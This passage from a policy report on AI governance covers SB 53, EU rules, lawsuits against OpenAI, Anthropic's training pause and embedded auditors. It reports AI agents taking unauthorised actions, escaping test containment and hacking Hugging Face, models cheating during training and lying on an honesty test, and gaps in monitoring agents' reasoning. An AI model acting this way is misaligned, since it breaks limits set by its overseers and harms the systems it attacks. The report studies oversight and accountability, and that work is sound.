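### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also made its first big changes after things had gone wrong. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous work. This is a stronger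 commitment than a fixed end date, because a team can't just wait for the date to pass.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off *pretraining* its next model. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, and longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei explained that the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The summer's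 failures may still have influenced it, but the delay is better evidence of commitment than it would have been if it had followed a new emergency.

It is less clear how much the delay achieves. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5–7% of six weeks. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that this estimate is probably slightly low. The group expects a larger effect from another Anthropic promise, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It predicts that keeping this wait in place throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Anthropic has so far adopted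 the wait only as an experiment.

These forecasts are about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, but Anthropic's main aim was to make its next model safer. Six weeks of security work could improve safety far more than a three-day delay, or it could leave the important weaknesses in place. Outsiders could tell which only if they knew what standard Anthropic set and how it decided that the model had met it.

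Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But a reputation for caution has benefits. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over. Other companies then take an interest in those practices. This is a good reason to think voluntary measures can spread, but it also suggests they may weaken if they stop attracting staff and customers, or if investors object. Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market less than two weeks before the announcement, and no law requires it to wait until January.

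### What law can reach

The EU code and California's SB 53 turn parts of leadership commitment into duties. The California column below is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Part of commitment | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Named responsibility | A board committee or independent body oversees risk, executives own it, and a separate executive monitors it | Large developers must describe their internal governance, but the law prescribes no roles |
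| Resources | Staff, money, information and computing power that suit the risks | No specific duty |
| Review before release | A report to the EU's AI Office that explains why the risks are acceptable | Large developers must describe how they review risks before they release a model or use it extensively themselves |
| Information for directors | Internal auditors, or an equivalent, tell the board whether risk management is adequate | Directors see reports from the anonymous staff channel at least every quarter |
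| Dissent | No retaliation against people who give authorities well-founded information about systemic risks | Legal protection for safety staff, and an anonymous channel at large developers |

The code is more specific about who is responsible for what. Its most useful rule is probably that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or products. OpenAI staff told the Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most everyday decisions about security. A company president also has to think about the business. But developers don't have to follow the code, because they can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Companies' pledges to the White House on safety teams and board review are also voluntary.

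California goes further in protecting *whistleblowers*, employees who report wrongdoing or danger. SB 53 bans frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee", someone whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the law does not mention journalists.

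If the company then demotes or fires the employee, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. The law also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that a group of OpenAI insiders complained about restrictive agreements of this kind in 2024.

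The new law's definition of a covered employee excludes most engineers, although an older California law protects any employee who reports a violation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the new law matters most when something is dangerous but legal. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* objects that the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, however dangerous. Someone also has to understand the reports, and the attorney general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

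The two OpenAI employees would have had trouble using the strongest of these protections. Their jobs would have had to involve the risks the law covers, and they would have needed either a violation to point to or grounds to fear a disaster large enough to count as catastrophic. The anonymous channel is easier to use because a covered employee needs only a good-faith belief. The company must update the employee every month and share the report within a quarter with all directors except any the report accuses. But OpenAI staff had already taken security worries to the board in earlier years. According to the Times, the problem was that executives ignored the warning, and a ban on retaliation doesn't require them to heed one.

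A legal duty can still give more influence to people inside a company who want to act. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at American technology companies. The interviewees had little authority over products and depended on support from senior leaders. They had more success when they could present a change as a response to regulation or as a way to improve the product. Concerns that fitted neither description tended not to lead to changes. These are people's accounts of their own influence, and most of the concerns were not about catastrophic risk. Still, the two employees at OpenAI might have had more success if they could have cited a rule that required monitoring.

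### What a regulator could look at

*Unsafe at any AUC* warns against treating safety culture as something a company can simply install. Culture comes from who has power, what managers reward and what people are used to. A company can appoint an official critic without changing anything. In experiments on group decisions, people who play devil's advocate have little effect when everyone knows they are playing a part. Before the Challenger launch, engineers sincerely and repeatedly objected to flying in the cold, but were overruled. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need real influence over the decision, as well as protection and access to information.

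Some practices can still help. Zohar's supervisors improved after a fairly simple intervention, and Kroll and colleagues accept that some kinds of team training work. Their argument is mainly a reason for regulators not to treat a training course or a review board as proof of safety.

They suggest borrowing a better model from the engineers who keep large websites running. These engineers agree with management on an *error budget*, the amount of failure a service may have before the company stops adding features. If a service is meant to work 99.9% of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes of downtime. Once the service has used that up, the company holds new launches. Executives can often override the rule, but they have to accept a formal review afterwards. The advantage is that leaders make the commitment before they know which launch it will delay.

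An AI developer could adopt a stricter version with no allowance for failure. It might promise that if a test agent reaches the internet without permission, all similar tests will stop until an independent team has explained how it happened. This rule would have stopped OpenAI's tests in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, because a team there had seen agents online. Error budgets work partly because downtime costs a company money. Where safety costs more than it earns, Kroll and colleagues expect the pressure to come from outside the company, for example through regulation.

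A regulator could then ask for records of what leaders did when safety and speed conflicted.

| Record | What it could reveal | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff's objections and the answer to each | Whether dissent ever changes a decision | Discourage people from objecting in writing |
| Overrides of stopping rules, with the executive's name | Who accepts risks, and how often | Write rules so loose that they never apply |
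| Tests and releases that safety concerns delayed | Whether safety ever beats the schedule | Announce an early date and then "delay" it |
| Age of unresolved audit findings | Whether managers fix known problems | Close findings without fixing them |
| Staff and computing power for safety, planned and actual | Whether the budget survives competition | Relabel product work as safety work |
| Anonymous staff surveys | Whether people expect a warning to make a difference | Survey only the teams likely to be positive |

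The EU code already lists survey results, and whether companies act on internal reports, as examples of signs of a healthy risk culture. California requires large developers to tell directors about reports from the anonymous channel, but not to tell the state how they resolved them. Adding that second requirement would take little effort. It resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal that the head of compliance tell the regulator whenever management overrules the compliance staff.

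Officials would have to treat the figures with some suspicion, because a company that records no objections, overrides or delays in a year of dangerous tests is more likely to have frightened or inattentive staff than perfect plans. Changes within one company over time would probably be more informative than comparisons between companies, since each would define an objection differently. If several regulators collected the same records for years, researchers could begin to check whether developers that listen to their safety staff have fewer containment failures. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so researchers would need to count near misses as well as serious incidents to have enough cases.

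## When can a government hold a company to its own safety policy?

A stopping rule that executives can override protects people only as long as the executives choose to follow it. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers for breaking their own safety rules. Governments can sometimes use older laws for the same purpose, and in November California sued OpenAI under two of them.

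### From a promise to a legal duty

Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American AI companies promised world leaders they would define levels of risk and the safeguards each level would trigger. Gallagher recounts this history in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep such promises.

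California's SB 53 built on these policies. Under the law's text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must:

1. write a framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, and how it manages risks from using the model internally
2. publish the framework on its website
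3. follow it
4. publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under the framework, and their results, by the time it releases a new model.

If the developer fails at any of these, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Amendments had lowered this maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Nobody else can sue for the penalty. Employees can go to court over retaliation, but a customer or a watchdog group that spots a broken promise can only complain to the state.

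The law prescribes which topics a developer's safety framework must cover, but the developer decides what the framework says about them. For example, a developer has to describe the thresholds it uses, but it can set them very high. It can also rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could also cover claims about a voluntary policy outside the official framework. The ban has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover violations of the framework. A developer that honestly misread its own rules could therefore still owe a fine, though probably a smaller one.

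### Other routes to court

SB 53 leaves other laws in force, so a developer that follows its framework perfectly can still lose a case under one of them.

| Route | What the plaintiff must prove | Who can sue | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer broke its framework, failed to publish or report something, or made a misleading statement | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
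| California's Unfair Competition Law | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | Court orders and restitution; government lawyers can also seek up to $2,500 per violation |
| A negotiated agreement | The company broke one of its terms | Usually the official who signed it | Whatever the agreement and the law behind it allow |
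| Negligence | Carelessness caused harm | Whoever suffered the harm, and sometimes a state | Usually damages |

*Consumer protection law* applies when a company advertises a precaution that it doesn't take. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California only has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, so good faith is less of a defence than under SB 53. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation, and the total depends on what a court counts as one violation. The maximum fine for 400 violations would be $1 million, the same as for one breach of SB 53. If a court counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

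The law may also let private groups sue without the attorney general. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders and argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from their models. The groups will first have to show that they lost money or property of their own. California's supreme court has accepted staff time that an organisation diverted to fight a harmful practice as such a loss, so the groups could meet this requirement, but that is far from certain.

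A government can seek a *negotiated agreement* when a company needs something from it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit public benefit corporation in October 2025 (Swift, 2025, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*). California's approval came with a binding agreement on security, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Politico reporting summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A company can't normally rewrite such an agreement alone, which makes it firmer than a framework under SB 53. But OpenAI needed approval because a nonprofit controlled it, and the state has no similar leverage over Google or Meta.

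Agreements that settle an investigation can also strengthen enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can fine one that breaks a settlement. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy settlement.

In a *negligence* case, the court decides whether a company took reasonable care. Courts consider what others in the industry do, so once most frontier developers have adopted a safeguard, the rest will find it harder to justify omitting it. Industry practice isn't decisive, though. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a weather broadcast would have warned their crews about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

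A court may also consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of what care was reasonable, though breaking them doesn't prove negligence. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that two of the ten counts in Florida's lawsuit over harm from ChatGPT, filed in June, are for negligence. Negligence claims are less useful for near misses, because the plaintiff needs an actual injury.

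### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous sentence

The first public dispute over SB 53's framework duty began about a month after the law took effect. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy it had used for years. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

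OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work alone for long periods. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the model's safety report, calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says OpenAI will clarify it. It also acknowledges that readers could take the existing text to require safeguards for any High-risk model the company uses internally. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous.

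OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High risk for hacking, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. For autonomy, it had no robust test and relied on substitutes, yet concluded that the safeguards weren't needed. If it had treated autonomy with the same caution, it would have needed the safeguards. According to the system card, OpenAI monitored internal use after the fact, and this monitoring would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report.

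None of this proves a violation. A court might accept OpenAI's reading, especially since its staff had tested the model and judged that it lacked the autonomy. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Google faced a similar complaint that month. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. By Gallagher's account, an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google pointed to the older model's risk evaluations. When the Midas Project asked again, Google said additional evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch, a claim that is hard for outsiders to check.

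### The missing risk tiers

A later complaint depends less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI published a separate policy for regulators, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers four categories of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in every category, with different safeguards for each tier.

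The Midas Project then looked for the tiers in OpenAI's safety reports and found none for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it may have broken its framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may have broken the separate duty to publish a summary of its assessments. The maximum fine would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier separately.

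OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed the models, was still "the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices align with regulatory requirements. That answer would be reasonable if the two policies covered the same risks, but according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the category outsiders most wanted to see after July.

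This is probably the strongest of the known allegations, because anyone can check whether a published report contains a tier. It is also the closest to a paperwork offence, since OpenAI could fix it by adding four numbers to each report, which might not make the models any safer.

### Did the July models cross OpenAI's highest level?

The most serious allegation is about a promise to stop. The Preparedness Framework's top level is "Critical", and OpenAI pledged to halt further development of a model that reached it until the company had specified suitable safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, describes two ways for a model to qualify in cybersecurity:

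- it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help
- it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models that attacked Hugging Face met this standard. Johnston also thought this could be disputed, because the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the agents may not have used the most severe kind. That objection applies only to the first way to qualify. The second is open to dispute over whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was new. When asked whether the models were Critical, OpenAI did not answer directly and said it was reviewing the incident.

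In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and released it. The release shows how little the pledge may require. As Nolan quotes the pledge, development can resume once OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security standards, and OpenAI decides what those are. The September rating doesn't settle whether the July models qualified as Critical.

It is also uncertain whether the pledge was legally binding. Nolan describes the Preparedness Framework as voluntary, and by July OpenAI had a separate document for regulators. If California accepts that only the regulatory document counts under SB 53, the pledge to halt is enforceable only indirectly, through the rules against misleading statements.

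### The governments' cases

The first responses to the July attack were letters and subpoenas. In August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, arguing that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve its records and to stop the tests until it could show they were safe. A letter can't compel a company to stop, but ignoring it would look bad in a later trial.

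California went further when Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's law on *public nuisance* (interference with a right that the whole community shares), but not SB 53. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 as evidence of an unlawful business practice.

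The state has practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, but the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is also asking for restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. Under the older laws, the state doesn't have to link every claim to a catastrophe that could kill or injure more than 50 people.

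The state argues that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it ran risky experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI instead removed safeguards from experimental models, missed signs of escape and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while publicly disclosing 27 such incidents. That disclosure would be misleading in law only if OpenAI had given people the impression that 27 was the full number or otherwise concealed something important.

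The nuisance claim is more legally ambitious. The state argues that businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments, but American courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. A California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against lead paint makers in 2017, while Oklahoma's supreme court overturned one against an opioid maker in 2021.

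OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state, however, says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The lawsuit is at an early stage, and these claims remain allegations.

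The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic but has not accused either company. It is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. In October it confirmed that it had sent them subpoenas, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs models.

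### Why companies may promise less

SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking a commitment in its safety framework, but doesn't penalize it for leaving that commitment out. Two developers could therefore behave identically, and only the one with the stricter framework would owe a fine. The wording of a commitment also affects whether the government can enforce it.

| Promise | What the attorney general would have to show |
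|---|---|
| "We will give every new model a risk tier" | A model has no tier |
| "We will pause if a model passes this test" | The model passed and work continued |
| "We will add safeguards if a model is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods" | The model has both abilities, even if nobody has a reliable test for one of them |
| "We will take appropriate measures" | No reasonable company would have thought the measures appropriate |

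A company's lawyers will tend to prefer promises from the bottom of this table.

Anthropic offers the clearest evidence that this is happening. It already had a detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but just before SB 53 took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic had supported SB 53, so hostility to regulation can't easily explain the choice.

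In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. The evidence suggests that SB 53 did not cause this change. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, cited competitors who were "blazing ahead". Both men were objecting to the burden of making such a promise alone, which would exist without any law. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model although no rule required it to, so a company that weakens its promise doesn't always become less cautious.

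Companies also bent their safety policies before those policies were enforceable. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and it argued that the limit didn't apply to coding. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit. The problem was easy to see because the policy gave a precise number.

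OpenAI's case partly contradicts the theory. Its regulatory document covers loss of control, which its voluntary one does not, so in that respect it promised regulators more. The likely reason is that the EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess four named risks, which are the same four that OpenAI chose.

### Setting a minimum

The European example suggests that a government can stop companies from cutting back their frameworks by specifying some of the contents. For instance, SB 53 could require every large developer to assess loss of control, say what result would make it stop a test, and name who makes that decision. Rivals would then carry similar burdens, which would answer part of Kaplan's objection. Ziosi and colleagues treat how much detail to require as one of the main choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

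Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has said that SB 53's lack of detail may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that politicians shouldn't write the technical rules, but would give the job to an expert body overseen by a regulator, as the United States does for accounting standards. A legislature could also specify which topics and decisions a safety policy must cover and let companies set the numbers. Such a law would go out of date more slowly than one that required a fixed test score, though a company could still choose lenient numbers.

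The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what a sentence meant, so requiring minimum contents would not have resolved it. Courts usually read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it and could have been clearer. If California had read safety frameworks the same way, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to clarify its wording before the release. The state could also make developers announce a weaker framework before relying on it, whereas SB 53 now gives them 30 days to publish the change. Both rules would work best alongside required minimum contents, because on their own they would give companies another reason to write short frameworks.

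## What do outside auditors of AI developers check, and how independent are they?

A clearly worded safety policy helps a regulator only if someone can find out whether the company followed it. Outsiders can see that a published report lacks a risk tier, but not whether a developer paused a dangerous test or had its monitors running on a given day. An auditor could find out by reading the company's records and talking to its staff. A few small organisations have begun to do this at Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms they negotiate with each company. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

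### Behaviour, controls and compliance

People use the phrase "AI audit" for at least three different jobs, and a good result in one says little about the others.

| What the auditor examines | Typical question | What the auditor needs | What an audit of OpenAI in June 2026 might have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Will it cheat, or break into other systems? | The model, preferably with its raw reasoning and versions from earlier in training | A tendency to cheat that grew during training |
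| The company's controls | Would anyone notice, and could they stop it? | Logs, security documents, interviews and permission to stage a failure | No monitoring of agents' reasoning in research tests |
| Compliance with a law or the company's own policy | Did the company do what the rule requires? | The rule, and records of what the company did | No published risk tiers for a new model |

The most familiar outside checks are tests of how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that the company has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. But outside teams have usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful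 external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it an *abstraction error* when an auditor correctly assesses what they examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, the auditor may test the flagship product while the company runs a riskier research model internally. The company may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the audit. Or it may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed to theft. The paper therefore recommends that auditors assess the whole company, including its unreleased models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

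Compliance audits can also separate two questions that companies tend to answer together, whether the risk of catastrophe is low and whether the company has applied its own rules correctly. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 discussed the danger that its models would automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set for itself as an early warning.

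### How sure can an auditor be?

Miles Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI developers. In a paper, he and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader should place in an audit's findings.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Reach conclusions mainly about particular systems, and rely heavily on information from the company | The best practice of late 2025; the paper's minimum for all frontier developers |
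| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | The paper's near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take little for granted, and examine the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels apply to all three kinds of audit. To check behaviour at AAL-1, an auditor might test a model supplied by the company and accept the company's word that customers get the same one. At AAL-2, the auditor would want evidence of what customers get. Ruling out deception is far harder because the auditor would have to be confident that no important model was missing from the list. The auditor could try to account for how the company's computing hardware was used, since a large unexplained block of computing time might be an undisclosed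 training run.

According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators in December 2025 had far less access than this. They used the same public service as any customer, and a company's next update could make their assessments obsolete. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach AAL-1.

The scheme's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments, and of a company that insures AI risks. Their experience qualifies them to write it, but their organisations would also benefit if laws required deep audits. Nobody has yet shown that an AAL-2 audit finds more real problems than an AAL-1 audit, though seeing more evidence probably helps.

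### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

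METR used this kind of access to study how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which no outsider could have estimated through a customer account. Over eleven weeks from August, METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but thought the true figure could plausibly be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the old rate (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

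Readers could check very little of it, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to state when a conclusion depended on something it had to leave out. It used the second right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public still has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

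On 27 November, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted material could help other developers move faster, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that concern about competitors did not justify withholding the material from a parliamentary committee.

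Publishing a method for faster AI research could make the race between companies worse, so Anthropic's motive for withholding it doesn't seem to be only commercial. But a few officials could still read the report in confidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend roughly this, with a summary for the public and the full report for directors, executives and sometimes regulators.

### OpenAI's four assessors

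OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The table also includes METR's work at Anthropic for comparison.

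| Assessor and company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risk reports, and how far AI speeds up its research | Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that its own tests missed | One training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; special rules for anything that staff tell them |
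| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; no published results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Training, internal use and the quality of the company's own monitoring are sensible subjects to examine after an incident that began in a research test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that it doesn't, and warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

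Outside assessors face the tightest limits when talking to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can approach Apollo's team, but the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either.

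These rules matter because of what went wrong in the summer. An auditor with access only to models and training data would not have learned that two employees had warned executives about weak monitoring months before the attack, or that on-call staff had decided on 27 June to let a worrying test continue. An engineer will also hesitate to mention a warning that managers ignored if the auditor has to tell the company about the conversation first. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

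The restriction on what Transluce may publish about internal models has a similar effect. Its staff will examine at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but they may publish results only about released models. Under this rule, they could not have published results about the model that did most of the damage in July. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, which is better than nothing, but the public will not see them in full.

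### Who controls the auditor?

METR, which relies on donations, takes no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI for its pilot, though the companies supply computing power. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the assessors still depend on the companies for access.

OpenAI agrees the scope with each assessor. It approves each Transluce staff member who enters the building and decides on each request for further access. METR has more freedom, since it sets its own priorities within the training run it is studying. OpenAI can request redactions and delays before publication, though it has agreed with Apollo not to request a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo can tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency"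 and treats it as essential to the agreement.

Meta-transparency is a safeguard because auditors will say in their reports if a company repeatedly blocks them. But it doesn't let them see anything the company withholds, and an auditor that hopes to be invited back may soften its complaints. METR admitted after the July incident that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators.

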